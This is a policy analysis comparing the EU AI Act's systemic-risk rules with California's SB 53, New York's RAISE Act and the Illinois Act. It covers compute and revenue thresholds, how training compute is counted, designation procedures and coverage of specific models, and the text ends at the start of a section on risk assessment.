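# EU and US State Rules for Frontier AI Models: Thresholds, Duties and Compliance with Several Laws at Once

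## Which laws are being compared, and when does each apply?

Four laws set safety rules for the companies that build the most capable AI models: the European Union's AI Act, California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act (the RAISE Act) and Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315, or the Illinois Act). Under each of them, a large developer must assess whether its models could contribute to very serious harm, for example by helping someone make a biological weapon, and report serious incidents to a public authority. Each also leads, directly or indirectly, to a written document in which the developer explains how it manages these dangers. The EU and California laws already apply. The New York and Illinois laws take effect on 1 January 2027, except for the Illinois Act's heaviest duties, which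 start in 2028.

### Models, weights and compute

The AI Act defines a general-purpose AI model as one that "displays significant generality" and can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. Familiar examples are the large language models behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. The state laws use the term "foundation model" for much the same thing. An AI system is the product that people use, including its interface, instructions and filters, and the model is the component that produces the answers. EU law has separate rules for models and systems.

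Developers train a model by running very large amounts of text, images or other data through a neural network and gradually adjusting the network's internal numbers, called model weights, to improve its outputs. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a 2026 comparison of frontier AI rules by Laura Caroli for the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, describes the weights as parameters that scale the signals passing between the network's neurons. The weights are stored as a set of files. Anyone who copies the files and has enough hardware can run the model without the developer's permission or safeguards, so all four laws address the security of the weights.

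Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). Some writers, including Caroli, expand the abbreviation as operations per second, but training compute is a total, not a speed. Legislators use it as a rough proxy for capability, partly because a developer can estimate it before anyone has tested the finished model. The AI Act presumes that a model carries systemic risk if its training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP, or ten trillion trillion operations. The state laws set their threshold ten times higher, at 10^26.

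### The four laws and their dates

The AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024. Most of it covers subjects other than frontier models, such as banned uses of AI and "high-risk" systems. One part sets duties for providers of general-purpose models, meaning the companies that develop them and place them on the EU market under their own name, wherever they are headquartered. Providers of models with systemic risk have extra duties, and these are the EU rules that resemble the state laws.

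Those duties have applied since 2 August 2025, but enforcement, including fines, began only on 2 August 2026, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ* on its guidelines for these models. Providers have until 2 August 2027 to bring models they placed on the market before August 2025 into compliance. The AI Office, which is part of the Commission, is the supervisor.

Governor Gavin Newsom of California signed SB 53 in September 2025, and it has applied since 1 January 2026. It covers "frontier developers", who have trained or begun to train a model above the 10^26-operation threshold, but most of its duties apply only to "large" ones, with annual revenue above $500 million. Its central concept is catastrophic risk, which is roughly the risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. Developers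 report incidents to the California Office of Emergency Services, and the state's attorney general brings enforcement cases.

New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, and the state amended it heavily the following March. *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, a summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster, describes a new office called DIGIT, within the Department of Financial Services, that will administer the law and can write further rules under it. As in California, the attorney general can seek penalties in court.

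The Illinois Act is the newest of the four. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) reports that Governor JB Pritzker signed it on 6 July 2026 despite the Trump administration's strong opposition to such state laws. The Act follows the California and New York model but, unlike those laws, also requires an annual audit by an independent third party. The Illinois Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security administers the law, and the attorney general enforces it.

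| Law | Became law | When its duties apply | Who administers and enforces it |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, rules for models with systemic risk | In force 1 August 2024 | 2 August 2025: duties begin. 2 August 2026: enforcement begins. 2 August 2027: deadline for models on the market before August 2025 | AI Office (European Commission) |
| SB 53 (California) | Signed September 2025 | 1 January 2026 | Office of Emergency Services; attorney general |
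| RAISE Act (New York) | Signed December 2025, amended March 2026 | 1 January 2027 | DIGIT (Department of Financial Services); attorney general |
| Illinois Act | Signed 6 July 2026 | 1 January 2027: most duties, including incident reports and a disclosure statement. 1 January 2028: safety framework and annual audit | Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security; attorney general |

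For large developers, the extra year in Illinois mainly postpones the audit. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models and publishes a comparison of the four laws, points out that Illinois's framework duty starts only after SB 53 and the RAISE Act have both taken effect. A large developer that offers its models across the United States will therefore need a published framework throughout 2027 anyway.

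### The layers of EU law

Each state put its requirements into a single statute, but in the EU a provider has to read several texts of differing legal force together.

The binding text is short. Under the EU AI Act's *Article 55*, the provider of a model with systemic risk has four duties:

- to evaluate the model with standardised, state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make it misbehave;
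- to assess and mitigate systemic risks at EU level, whether they come from developing the model, placing it on the market or using it;
- to track serious incidents and report them to the AI Office "without undue delay";
- to protect the model and its physical infrastructure with adequate cybersecurity.

These duties add to the ones all providers of general-purpose models share, such as keeping technical documentation and having a copyright policy. Systemic risk here means a risk specific to the most capable models that could significantly affect the EU market, through the model's reach or through harm to health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The article does not define "undue delay" in days or specify which attackers the cybersecurity must be able to stop.

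Those details are in the Code of Practice. Independent experts drafted it in a process involving companies, academics and civil society, and the Commission published it on 10 July 2025. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* describes the Code's three chapters. The transparency and copyright chapters are for every provider of a general-purpose model. The Safety and Security chapter, which is the one to compare with the state laws, is for the small number of companies whose models carry systemic risk.

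The Code is voluntary. The Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, have confirmed that it is an adequate way to show compliance, so a signatory can demonstrate that it meets Article 55 by following the Code. However, the Code gives less protection than a harmonised standard, which is a European technical standard drawn up at the Commission's request. Under Article 55, a provider gains a presumption of conformity only by following a harmonised standard. This presumption means that the regulator must start by assuming that the provider complies. The article lets providers rely on codes of practice until such a standard exists.

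The Commission's guidelines explain when a model counts as general-purpose, which company is its provider and what placing it on the market means. They are not legally binding, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively. However, the Commission has stated that it will base its enforcement on the guidelines, so a provider that departs from them should expect to defend its own reading of the Act.

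A company that has not signed the Code still has all four duties. It must show the Commission "alternative adequate means" of compliance and argue why they are adequate. For the first year, the European Commission also promised that the AI Office would treat signatories as acting in good faith if they had not yet carried out every commitment. That period ended on 2 August 2026. The main disadvantage left for a non-signatory is that it has to write its own argument for compliance, while a signatory can take most of that argument from the Code.

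As of September 2026, the Commission listed 21 signatories to the whole Code. The best known are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon, IBM and the French developer Mistral AI. The others are Aleph Alpha, Cohere, Black Forest Labs, ServiceNow, WRITER, Bria AI, Pleias, LINAGORA, Almawave, Domyn, Fastweb, Dweve, Open Hippo and AI Studio Delta. xAI has signed only the Safety and Security chapter and must show by other means that it meets the transparency and copyright duties. Meta is the most prominent company that has not signed, and none of the leading Chinese developers, such as DeepSeek, is on the list. The list is somewhat shorter than it was on 1 August 2025, when Kroet (2025) reported in Euronews that 26 companies were among the first to sign. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and IBM, the large companies in that report, are still on it. The AI Office chairs a task force of signatories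 that works on applying the Code consistently. The task force first met on 30 January 2026 (Bertuzzi, 2026, *AI model developers see EU launch task force*).

### What the 2026 omnibus changed

In July 2026 the EU amended the AI Act through a package known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. The package postponed rules for high-risk AI systems but not those for general-purpose models, though many summaries reported that the EU had delayed the Act. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) gives the new dates as December 2027 for most high-risk systems and August 2028 for those in already regulated products. The amending law, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), has been in force since 27 July. It leaves unchanged Articles 51 to 55, the date on which they began to apply, and the articles on fining model providers.

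The omnibus did change the status of the Code by removing the Commission's power to approve codes of practice through an implementing act, a formal legal instrument. According to the preamble, formal approval is not strictly necessary because codes have "limited legal effect" and confer no presumption of conformity. The Commission now assesses whether a code is adequate and publishes the result. Article 55 still refers to providers who do not adhere to an "approved" code, but this inconsistency probably matters little, since the preamble also provides that providers should be able to rely on codes the Commission has assessed as adequate.

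The omnibus also made the AI Office the only supervisor for most AI systems that run on a model from the same company or corporate group, so a developer that sells a chatbot built on its own model will usually answer to one EU authority for both. The omnibus gave the office new powers to carry out inspections and impose penalties for this work. The regulation confines these powers to AI systems, although *Digital Omnibus on AI*, an explainer on an independent website, describes them as powers over providers of general-purpose models. The Commission's powers over the models come from older articles, which the omnibus did not change.

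### How the texts came to resemble each other

The earliest influential text was President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of 2023, which used a compute threshold to identify the most advanced models. According to CSIS, most state bills still use that threshold as their reference point. EU negotiators, who were working on their own rules for such models at about the same time, also used it as a benchmark but chose a lower figure. The Trump administration has since moved away from the order's approach.

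California's first attempt at a law went well beyond the order. SB 1047, a bill by State Senator Scott Wiener, would have placed duties on developers, operators of computing clusters and auditors, and would have required developers to be able to shut a model down completely. Caroli judges that it went much further than the AI Act. Newsom vetoed it in September 2024, objecting that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialised ones might prove just as dangerous. Yet SB 53, which he signed a year later, also applies only to very large models, so model size was probably not the decisive problem. The biggest change from SB 1047 was that the duties were lighter.

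Newsom had also commissioned a study from outside experts. Their *California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, published in June 2025, recommended transparency, third-party evaluation and whistleblower protection. Wiener's new bill, SB 53, took up transparency and whistleblower protection. A requirement that developers hire a third-party evaluator was added to the draft in July 2025, but the final text only requires them to disclose whether they used one. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, defends mandated transparency as the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than prescriptive rules can.

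The three state laws are alike because New York and Illinois copied California's. When New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, the act had a different test for which developers were large enough to cover. The amendment of March 2026 replaced that test with California's revenue threshold, lowered the penalties and delayed the start to January 2027. Morrison Foerster finds that the two laws now share a definition of catastrophic risk and require the same kind of safety framework and transparency report. Illinois then built on the same template and added an audit, restoring the outside scrutiny that California had dropped.

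Caroli argues that the state laws resemble the EU's because the texts evolved together, and thinks the "Brussels effect" is unlikely to be the main cause. The legal scholar Anu Bradford uses that term for the way EU rules spread abroad because companies and governments adapt to so large a market. The dates fit Caroli's account, since the Commission published the Code while California's legislature was still working on SB 53. Some of the same people were also involved in both places. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio campaigned for SB 1047 and, shortly after the veto, began chairing the Code's working group on technical risk mitigation. Rishi Bommasani, a Stanford researcher, is vice-chair of the Code's transparency group and a co-author of the California report. Many of the same civil society organisations took part on both sides of the Atlantic, as did the same few companies, including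 OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta.

Caroli grants that Europe may have had some influence on the state laws, and the shared advisers could have brought European drafts to Sacramento. But European influence alone doesn't easily explain SB 1047, which was stricter than the law it would have had to imitate, or the compute threshold, which the states took from the federal government. Company practice probably mattered a good deal too. Leading AI companies had signed the Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments in May 2024, and in 2025 researchers at the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative found that the safety frameworks companies had already published were largely in line with the Code. To a considerable extent, legislators on both continents wrote into law what the leading developers were already doing or had promised to do.

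The laws are more alike in their methods than in their scope. Caroli finds the same core steps in nearly every text: assessing the risks, reducing them, writing a framework and publishing at least part of it. The EU's rules cover more models and more kinds of risk and harm than any of the state laws.

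## Which models and developers does each law cover?

The EU and state compute thresholds differ in legal effect as well as size. In the EU, a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP is presumed to pose systemic risk, but the provider can contest this, and the Commission can also designate models below the threshold. In California, New York and Illinois, 10^26 operations is part of the definition of a frontier model, and no regulator can lower that figure to cover a smaller model that is dangerous or waive it for a larger one that is harmless.

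### The EU test

Under the AI Act, only a general-purpose model can be classed as having systemic risk. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model contains no number, so the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) provide an indicative test. A model meets it if its training compute exceeds 10^23 FLOP and it can generate text or speech, or turn text into images or video. The Commission chose 10^23 because a model with a billion parameters typically needs about that much compute to train. A model that passes the test but can only transcribe speech is not general-purpose. A model can also exceptionally qualify without passing, if it competently performs a wide range of distinct tasks.

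A general-purpose model carries systemic risk if it has "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. This standard rises as the most advanced models improve. Compute serves as a simpler proxy for these capabilities. According to the European Commission's *Article 51* page, the compute threshold stays at 10^25 FLOP until the Commission amends it through a delegated act, which can update parts of a law without a new law being passed.

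The European Commission's *Article 52* requires a provider to notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that its model will cross it. The notice is often due before training starts. Developers reserve computing capacity well in advance, so the guidelines expect them to estimate total compute before pretraining, the main training run, in which the model learns its general abilities from a very large body of data. The notice must give the estimate to two significant figures and explain the method. A provider whose estimate is below the threshold must keep monitoring its compute, because later work on the same model can still push the total above it.

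With the notice, the provider may argue that its model is an exception and poses no systemic risk, but the provider bears the burden of proof. The most promising argument is that the model is less capable than the leading ones, and the European Commission wants to see actual or forecast benchmark results that support this. The Commission will also consider how far the model exceeds 10^25 FLOP, so a provider whose model is just over that threshold should have a realistic chance if the leading models are well ahead of it. A provider can't succeed by pointing to its safeguards, because the Commission considers that a model with good safeguards still poses a risk, which the provider is managing.

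Filing such an argument does not suspend any duties. If the Commission rejects it, the duties have applied since the model met the condition. The provider has a right to see a draft of the rejection and respond before it becomes final. If the Commission accepts the argument, the duties end when it informs the provider. The provider must notify the Commission again if the underlying facts change substantially.

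The Commission can also designate a general-purpose model below the threshold, either on its own initiative or after an alert from the Act's scientific panel of experts. It must consider the criteria in Annex XIII, which include the number of parameters, the quality or size of the data set and the amount of compute. Mishcon de Reya's *Criteria for the designation of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk* reproduces these criteria. For a model designated this way, the duties begin only when the provider learns of the decision. After six months the provider may ask for a reassessment, but only for new reasons that have arisen since the designation. If the request fails, it must wait another six months before asking again.

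The Commission can also designate a model when its provider should have notified the Commission but did not. Such a provider already had the duties before designation and may be fined. The Commission must publish a list of models with systemic risk and keep it up to date, while protecting trade secrets.

### The states' two tiers

The state test has fewer steps. The New York State Legislature's *Section 1420 Definitions* (2026) defines a foundation model as one that is trained on a broad data set, designed for generality of output and adaptable to a wide range of distinctive tasks. A frontier model is a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 operations, and a company counts as a frontier developer once it begins training a model with the intention of using that much compute. Gluck's *Comparison of California’s SB 53 and New York’s RAISE Act*, published by the Future of Privacy Forum,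 a Washington think tank, finds that California uses the same definitions. Illinois uses them too.

Developers do not have to notify anyone when a model crosses the threshold, but they also cannot have a model exempted by arguing that it is harmless. Changing the threshold takes new legislation. California's Department of Technology may recommend new definitions to the legislature, and New York's DIGIT will include any recommended changes in a yearly report starting in 2028. DIGIT can also write regulations to carry out the statute, for example by adding reporting requirements, but it cannot change the threshold, because the statute itself sets it.

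A draft of California's SB 53 included a more flexible provision, which the final act omits. The draft, which CSIS quotes, would have required the attorney general to report to the legislature on finding that smaller or less advanced developers might create substantial catastrophic risk. Covering those developers would still have required a further law. CSIS compares this provision to the EU's designation power but calls it slower and more democratic.

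The $500 million test for large frontier developers applies to the combined gross revenue of a developer and its affiliates in the preceding calendar year. New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* divides the duties as follows.

| Every frontier developer | Only large frontier developers |
|---|---|
| Publish a transparency report with basic facts about each new frontier model, such as its release date, intended uses and restrictions | Write, publish and follow a frontier AI framework |
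| Report critical safety incidents | Add summaries of catastrophic risk assessments to the transparency report |
| Make no materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk | Send the state regular summaries of risks from internal use of frontier models |
| | Make no materially false or misleading statement about following the framework |
| | File a disclosure statement and pay a share of the administration costs |

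California splits the framework, transparency report, internal-use summaries and incident reports in the same way. It requires no disclosure statement, but its whistleblower protections bind every frontier developer.

Frontier developers below the revenue threshold still have some duties, although some summaries wrongly present the revenue test as a condition of all coverage. CSIS, for example, describes SB 53 as covering only models whose developer had revenue of at least $500 million. A start-up that relied on this description could miss its duties to publish a transparency report and report incidents. However, the civil penalties in both California and New York apply only to large frontier developers, so there are few means of enforcing these duties against small ones.

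#### How the revenue test works

The test uses the previous calendar year's revenue, so a fast-growing company enters the upper tier late. For example, if a start-up has revenue of $300 million in 2026 and $900 million in 2027, and trains a frontier model in 2027, it remains an ordinary frontier developer throughout 2027. It becomes a large one on 1 January 2028. If its revenue falls to $450 million in 2028, it leaves the upper tier on 1 January 2029.

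Affiliates' revenue can affect a developer's tier more than the developer's own growth. New York defines an affiliate as a person that controls the developer, is controlled by it, or is under common control with it. A laboratory that earns $20 million a year is therefore a large frontier developer if its parent company earns $5 billion, even if all of it comes from advertising. An investor with a minority stake and no control is not an affiliate, so a laboratory with billions of dollars of outside investment and few customers can stay in the lower tier.

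#### New York's original thresholds

According to CSIS, an earlier version of New York's RAISE Act covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a compute cost of at least $100 million. It also covered distilled models whose compute cost was at least $5 million. Distillation means training a smaller model on the outputs of a larger one, which can transfer much of the larger model's ability at a fraction of the cost.

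Caroli thinks that legislators added the distillation rule because of R1, a model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025 at a reported cost of about $6 million. The rule would not have covered small models that developers made powerful in some other way, and Caroli suggests that legislators removed it because they realised this. That may be right, but the desire to match California could explain the change by itself. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley, reports that Governor Hochul negotiated the amendment with lawmakers after they had passed the bill.

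Under a cost threshold, a developer's choice of which runs to include could decide whether the law applies. CSIS notes that R1's total development compute seems to have cost much more than the reported $6 million. Hardware prices also fall, so a fixed sum buys more compute each year. The compute threshold avoids price accounting and the effect of inflation, but it still requires a rule about which computations to count.

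### How to count compute

Most large language models process text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For a dense model, in which every parameter takes part in processing every token, the guidelines give a simple approximation:

compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The six is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token. About two are for running the token forward through the network to make a prediction, and about four are for working backwards to calculate how each parameter should change.

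| Training | Calculation | EU line (10^25) | State line (10^26) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 billion parameters, 15 trillion tokens | 6 × (7 × 10^10) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 6.3 × 10^24 | Below | Below |
| 405 billion parameters, 15.6 trillion tokens | 6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13) = 3.8 × 10^25 | Above | Below |
| Pretraining, then reinforcement learning | 8 × 10^25 + 3 × 10^25 = 1.1 × 10^26 | Above | Above |

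The 70-billion-parameter model is a general-purpose model in the EU because it is far above 10^23 FLOP, but its provider has only the basic duties. In the last example, neither training stage alone exceeds the state threshold of 10^26 operations, but the two together do, and New York's definition counts compute from "any subsequent fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other material modifications". Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller, more specialised data set. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks and the developer's software adjusts its weights according to how well it did. If the developer planned both stages from the beginning, it became a frontier developer when pretraining started, because the definition includes developers who intend to use that much compute.

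Under the guidelines, a developer can also calculate training compute from its hardware by multiplying the number of chips, the training time in seconds, each chip's peak speed and the share of that speed achieved. In one of its examples, the Commission uses 20,000 Nvidia H100 chips, each with a peak of 989 trillion operations per second, running at 50% of peak. Such a cluster performs about 10^19 operations per second, so it would pass the EU threshold in about 12 days and the state threshold in about 117.

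#### What the EU count includes

The European Commission generally wants providers to count all compute that contributes to a model's capabilities, including pretraining, fine-tuning and the production of synthetic data (training material generated by another model). If the synthetic data is not publicly accessible, the provider must include the compute used to generate even the data it discarded. A provider that generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10 must count the compute for all 100. A provider that builds a model by merging the weights of existing models must also include the compute that went into those models.

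Several things do not count:

- generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible;
- evaluations and red-teaming (attempts to make the model misbehave), which measure the model without improving it;
- experiments that only teach the researchers something, including failed ones;
- training the larger "parent" model used in distillation;
- training auxiliary models, such as the reward models that score answers during reinforcement learning.

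The synthetic data rule can determine whether a model crosses the EU threshold. Suppose that one trillion of the 70-billion-parameter model's 15 trillion training tokens are synthetic, and that the developer selected them from five trillion tokens privately generated by a 400-billion-parameter model. Generating text needs only the forward pass, which takes about two operations per parameter per token, so generating all five trillion tokens adds 2 × (4 × 10^11) × (5 × 10^12) = 4 × 10^24 FLOP. The total rises from 6.3 × 10^24 to 1.03 × 10^25 FLOP, just over the threshold. If the synthetic data were public, the model would stay below it.

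A small model distilled from a parent trained with 10^26 FLOP can inherit much of the parent's ability. The developer has to count only the compute used to train the small model and to generate any private data, not the compute used to train the parent. The EU presumption can therefore fail to cover the kind of model that New York's abandoned rule was meant to cover, although the Commission could still designate it.

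Estimates may be off by up to 30%, so a provider that reports 9 × 10^24 FLOP could have used anything from 6.3 × 10^24 to 1.17 × 10^25, a range that includes the threshold. The guidelines therefore require providers to document their assumptions and keep monitoring.

New York's text has no error margin and does not mention synthetic data, discarded experiments or merged models. A developer close to 10^26 operations has to decide whether "computing for the original training run" includes generating the data for that run. Coverage can depend on the answer, because the state laws do not let a developer argue that its model is not actually dangerous. Counting the computing used to generate synthetic data would be the cautious choice.

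### Companies that modify another developer's model

Many companies train existing models further. Under the EU guidelines, a model that its original developer trains further is still the same model, but another company that modifies it can become the provider of a new one. The Commission's indicative threshold for this is a modification that uses more than a third of the original model's training compute.

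For a model trained with 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, the modifier would have to use about 1.3 × 10^25. If the modifier does not know the original figure and cannot estimate it, the cutoff is instead a third of the relevant threshold, or about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP for a model with systemic risk and 3.3 × 10^22 for any other general-purpose model. The Commission chose a relative test because training on the same additional data takes more compute for a larger model.

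A company that modifies a systemic-risk model enough to meet this test becomes the provider of a systemic-risk model itself. It must notify the European Commission and carry out its own risk assessment, on the theory that the original provider could not have foreseen so large a change. But it only has to document its modification. The Commission thinks few modifications are this large today but expects more as companies use more compute on them.

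The state definitions are harder to apply. New York counts the original training run and later modifications together, so even a lightly fine-tuned copy of a frontier model exceeds 10^26 operations. However, a frontier developer is a person who "has used, or intends to use" that much computing power, so on the most natural reading, a company that modifies a model becomes a frontier developer only if its own work exceeds 10^26 operations. If the original model took 2 × 10^26 FLOP to train, the company would become an EU provider once its modifications used about 6.7 × 10^25 FLOP, and a frontier developer in New York once they exceeded 10^26.

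### Territory, internal use and open models

The AI Act applies to providers that place a model on the EU market. Selling access through an application programming interface (API), which lets other software send requests to the model, counts as doing so, as does offering a download, a chatbot or a mobile app. A developer is also the provider if a customer outside the EU builds its model into a product and sells that product in the EU, unless the developer has clearly and unequivocally excluded EU distribution and use. If it has excluded them, the customer becomes the provider.

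New York's law applies to frontier models "developed, deployed, or operating in whole or in part in New York State", while California's SB 53 has no such clause. Gluck points out that SB 53 is not limited to developers based in California, and that Newsom presented it as a blueprint for use beyond the state. The difference is unlikely to matter for a model available throughout the United States.

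A more important difference is that the state laws apply when a model is trained, while the EU rules apply when it is placed on the market. A laboratory that trains a frontier model in New York and never releases it is still a frontier developer, and if it is large, its framework has to cover internal use. The EU definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used only for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. However, internal use counts as placing a model on the market if that use is essential to a product or service for others, or if it affects the rights of people in the EU. A company that uses an unreleased model to help run a service for EU customers may therefore have EU duties for that model, while a company that only experiments with one probably does not.

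Open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, have no general exemption. The AI Act exempts providers of some free and open-source models from certain documentation duties and, if they are based outside the EU, from appointing a representative there. These exemptions do not apply to models with systemic risk. Many open-weight models would not qualify anyway, because their licences forbid commercial use or require large businesses to buy a separate licence. New York has no special rule for open models, and its definition of deployment includes making a model available for copying or modification. Publishing the weights of a frontier model therefore triggers the duty to publish a transparency report.

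New York exempts accredited colleges and universities in the state to the extent that they are doing academic research on AI models. It also exempts the Empire AI consortium, a partnership that provides computing power for research. California has no university exemption. New York's law leaves out government laboratories because its definition of a person covers only nongovernmental organisations. Under the AI Act, a provider can be a public authority.

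### How many models and developers are covered?

The number of models above each threshold is uncertain because developers rarely publish how much compute they used for training. Most counts rely on Epoch AI, a research organisation that estimates training compute from public information. According to CSIS, Epoch AI's data in May 2026 included three models above 10^26 FLOP (xAI's Grok 3 and Grok 4, and OpenAI's GPT-4.5) and about fifteen more between 10^25 and 10^26. By these estimates, the EU presumption covered about eighteen models and the state definition covered three.

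The real number of models above 10^26 is probably higher than the three counted in May 2026. Epoch AI identifies Grok 3, released in February 2025, as the first model in its data to pass that level. It projected from past growth that there would be around 30 by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by the start of 2030. The May 2026 count is far below 30. Training may have grown more slowly than the projection assumed, but it is also likely that many large models are missing from the count because outsiders can't estimate their compute with any confidence. The projection includes only notable models that their developers have announced, so unreleased models would add to the total.

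Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 was trained with 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP, but it labels the figure "speculative" and gives a range from 5 × 10^25 to 2 × 10^26. It reasons that Opus 4 almost certainly used more compute than Claude Sonnet 3.5, a smaller model that probably used between 1 × 10^25 and 4 × 10^25. The whole range for Opus 4 is above the EU threshold, but the state threshold falls within it. Anthropic can tell whether Opus 4 is a frontier model in California, but an outsider relying on this estimate cannot.

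Some models are more clearly between the two thresholds. Epoch AI estimates that Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 each used about 5 × 10^25 FLOP, and that Doubao-pro, from the Chinese company ByteDance, used 2.5 × 10^25. The Doubao estimate is one of the firmer ones because it is based on the model's parameter count and data set size. If ByteDance offered that model in the EU, the model would fall under the EU presumption, but it would not make ByteDance a frontier developer. ByteDance's revenue would not change this, since the revenue test applies only to companies that have passed the compute test.

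For Google and Anthropic, the gap probably affects individual models more than the company. A developer that has trained one frontier model has to publish a framework if it is large enough, but both the framework and the transparency reports concern its frontier models. Its smaller models can stay outside the state rules while the EU requires a full risk assessment for each one above 10^25 FLOP. The possible combinations look like this:

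| Model and developer | EU | California and New York |
|---|---|---|
| 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, on the EU market, any revenue | All systemic-risk duties | None for this model |
| 1.1 × 10^26 FLOP, on the EU market, revenue of $100 million | All systemic-risk duties | Basic duties only |
| 1.1 × 10^26 FLOP, on the EU market, revenue of $2 billion | All systemic-risk duties | All duties |
| 1.1 × 10^26 FLOP, available only in the United States, revenue of $2 billion | None | All duties |
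| 5 × 10^24 FLOP, on the EU market, designated by the Commission | All systemic-risk duties | None for this model |

The second row describes a well-funded start-up. The EU has no revenue threshold for its systemic-risk duties, so a young company with one very large model has the same list of duties as Google.

Public registers may eventually reduce the guesswork about which models and developers are covered. The Commission will list models with systemic risk, and New York will name the large frontier developers that have filed disclosure statements. Neither register will identify smaller companies that have trained a frontier model.

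### Is compute a good measure of danger?

Newsom objected to SB 1047 on the grounds that small, specialised models might be just as dangerous as large ones, and the best-developed example comes from biology. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (Qureshi, Griffith et al., 2026) examines EvolutionaryScale's family of protein-design models. A user supplies part of a protein's sequence, structure or function, and the model fills in the rest. This is useful for developing vaccines and treatments, but it might also help someone design a more dangerous pathogen. The smallest version, with 1.4 billion parameters, is free to download, while the company offers the two larger ones only through an API with safety filters.

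The paper divides a biological attack into seven steps, from forming the intention to releasing the agent. Based on the model's documentation, the researchers judge that ESM3 could make four of them easier: design, learning from tests, building and weaponisation. They did not measure whether anyone could do more with ESM3 than without it, and they acknowledge that obtaining materials, getting into a laboratory and avoiding detection remain serious obstacles. Other researchers they cite think that current biological tools are unlikely to add much to real-world risk. The case is therefore stronger evidence of a gap in the law than of a danger from the model.

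ESM3 does not produce human language, so it fails the Commission's test for a general-purpose model, and the Commission can designate only general-purpose models. This is odd, because Annex XIII mentions biological sequences among the types of input and output to consider. Its drafters seem to have expected some biological models to be eligible.

ESM3 is also far below the compute thresholds, probably further than Qureshi and colleagues realise. They report that the smallest version used 1.07 × 10^24 FLOP on 771 billion tokens, which is ten times the 10^23 threshold for general-purpose models. But 6 × 1.4 billion parameters × 771 billion tokens is only about 6.5 × 10^21 FLOP. Reaching the reported figure would take about 165 passes through the data. The largest version, with 98 billion parameters, would need only a little over two passes, so the figure almost certainly belongs to that version.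 If so, the smallest version, which is freely downloadable, fails the Commission's general-purpose test on compute as well as on language.

The paper proposes several remedies. Without new legislation, the Commission could read "general-purpose" more broadly and then designate ESM3, or it could revise its guidelines to recognise models that perform many different tasks within one scientific field. The broader reading is plausible because the guidelines already allow exceptions to the language test, although a provider could challenge it in court. Parliament and the member states could also amend the Act to let the Commission designate a dangerous model whether or not it is general-purpose, which would be more secure but slower. The state laws offer no comparable route. Even the largest ESM3 used about 1% of the compute needed to qualify as a frontier model, and only a legislature could change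 that threshold.

ESM3 is a strong argument against using compute as the only test, but a weaker argument against using it as the first test. The European Commission calls compute "an imperfect proxy" for generality and capability, but defends it as practical because it combines a model's size and the amount of its training data in one number that providers can estimate fairly easily, even before training. Capability tests measure more directly what legislators care about, but someone has to decide which models to test. Requiring every developer to run expensive biological and cyber evaluations would burden thousands of companies whose models pose little risk.

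Compute works reasonably well as a first filter for identifying which general-purpose language models are worth examining, and its mistakes matter less if someone can correct them. The EU allows rebuttal for harmless models above the threshold and designation of dangerous general-purpose models below it, while the states have neither procedure. The states' higher threshold covers fewer harmless models but misses more of the dangerous small ones.

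Any fixed compute threshold also becomes outdated. More efficient training lets developers reach a given level of capability with less compute, and growing budgets bring more ordinary models over the threshold. Bertuzzi reported in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* (July 2025) that France and Germany wanted a higher EU threshold to reduce the burden on their own companies, and that Bengio and other experts supported a revision. According to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026), an internal Commission note listed a review among the priorities for 2026 but set aside work on the systemic-risk criteria.

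By April 2026 the Commission had still not committed to changing the threshold, although Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, expected tens of models to exceed it within months. Raising it to 10^26 FLOP would align the EU with the states but, on the May 2026 count, remove the presumption of systemic risk from about fifteen models. The Commission would then have to designate individually any of them that it still considered risky. The states will face the same question later. If Epoch AI's projection of more than 200 models above 10^26 FLOP by 2030 is roughly right, the states' definition of a frontier model will by then include many that are far from the frontier.

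## Which risks must be assessed, and how must models be tested?

EU law requires the provider of a model with systemic risk to assess a wide range of possible harms and to test the model with state-of-the-art methods. The state laws cover a shorter list of more extreme harms and let each developer design its own tests, as long as it describes them publicly and carries them out as described.

### Systemic risk and catastrophic risk

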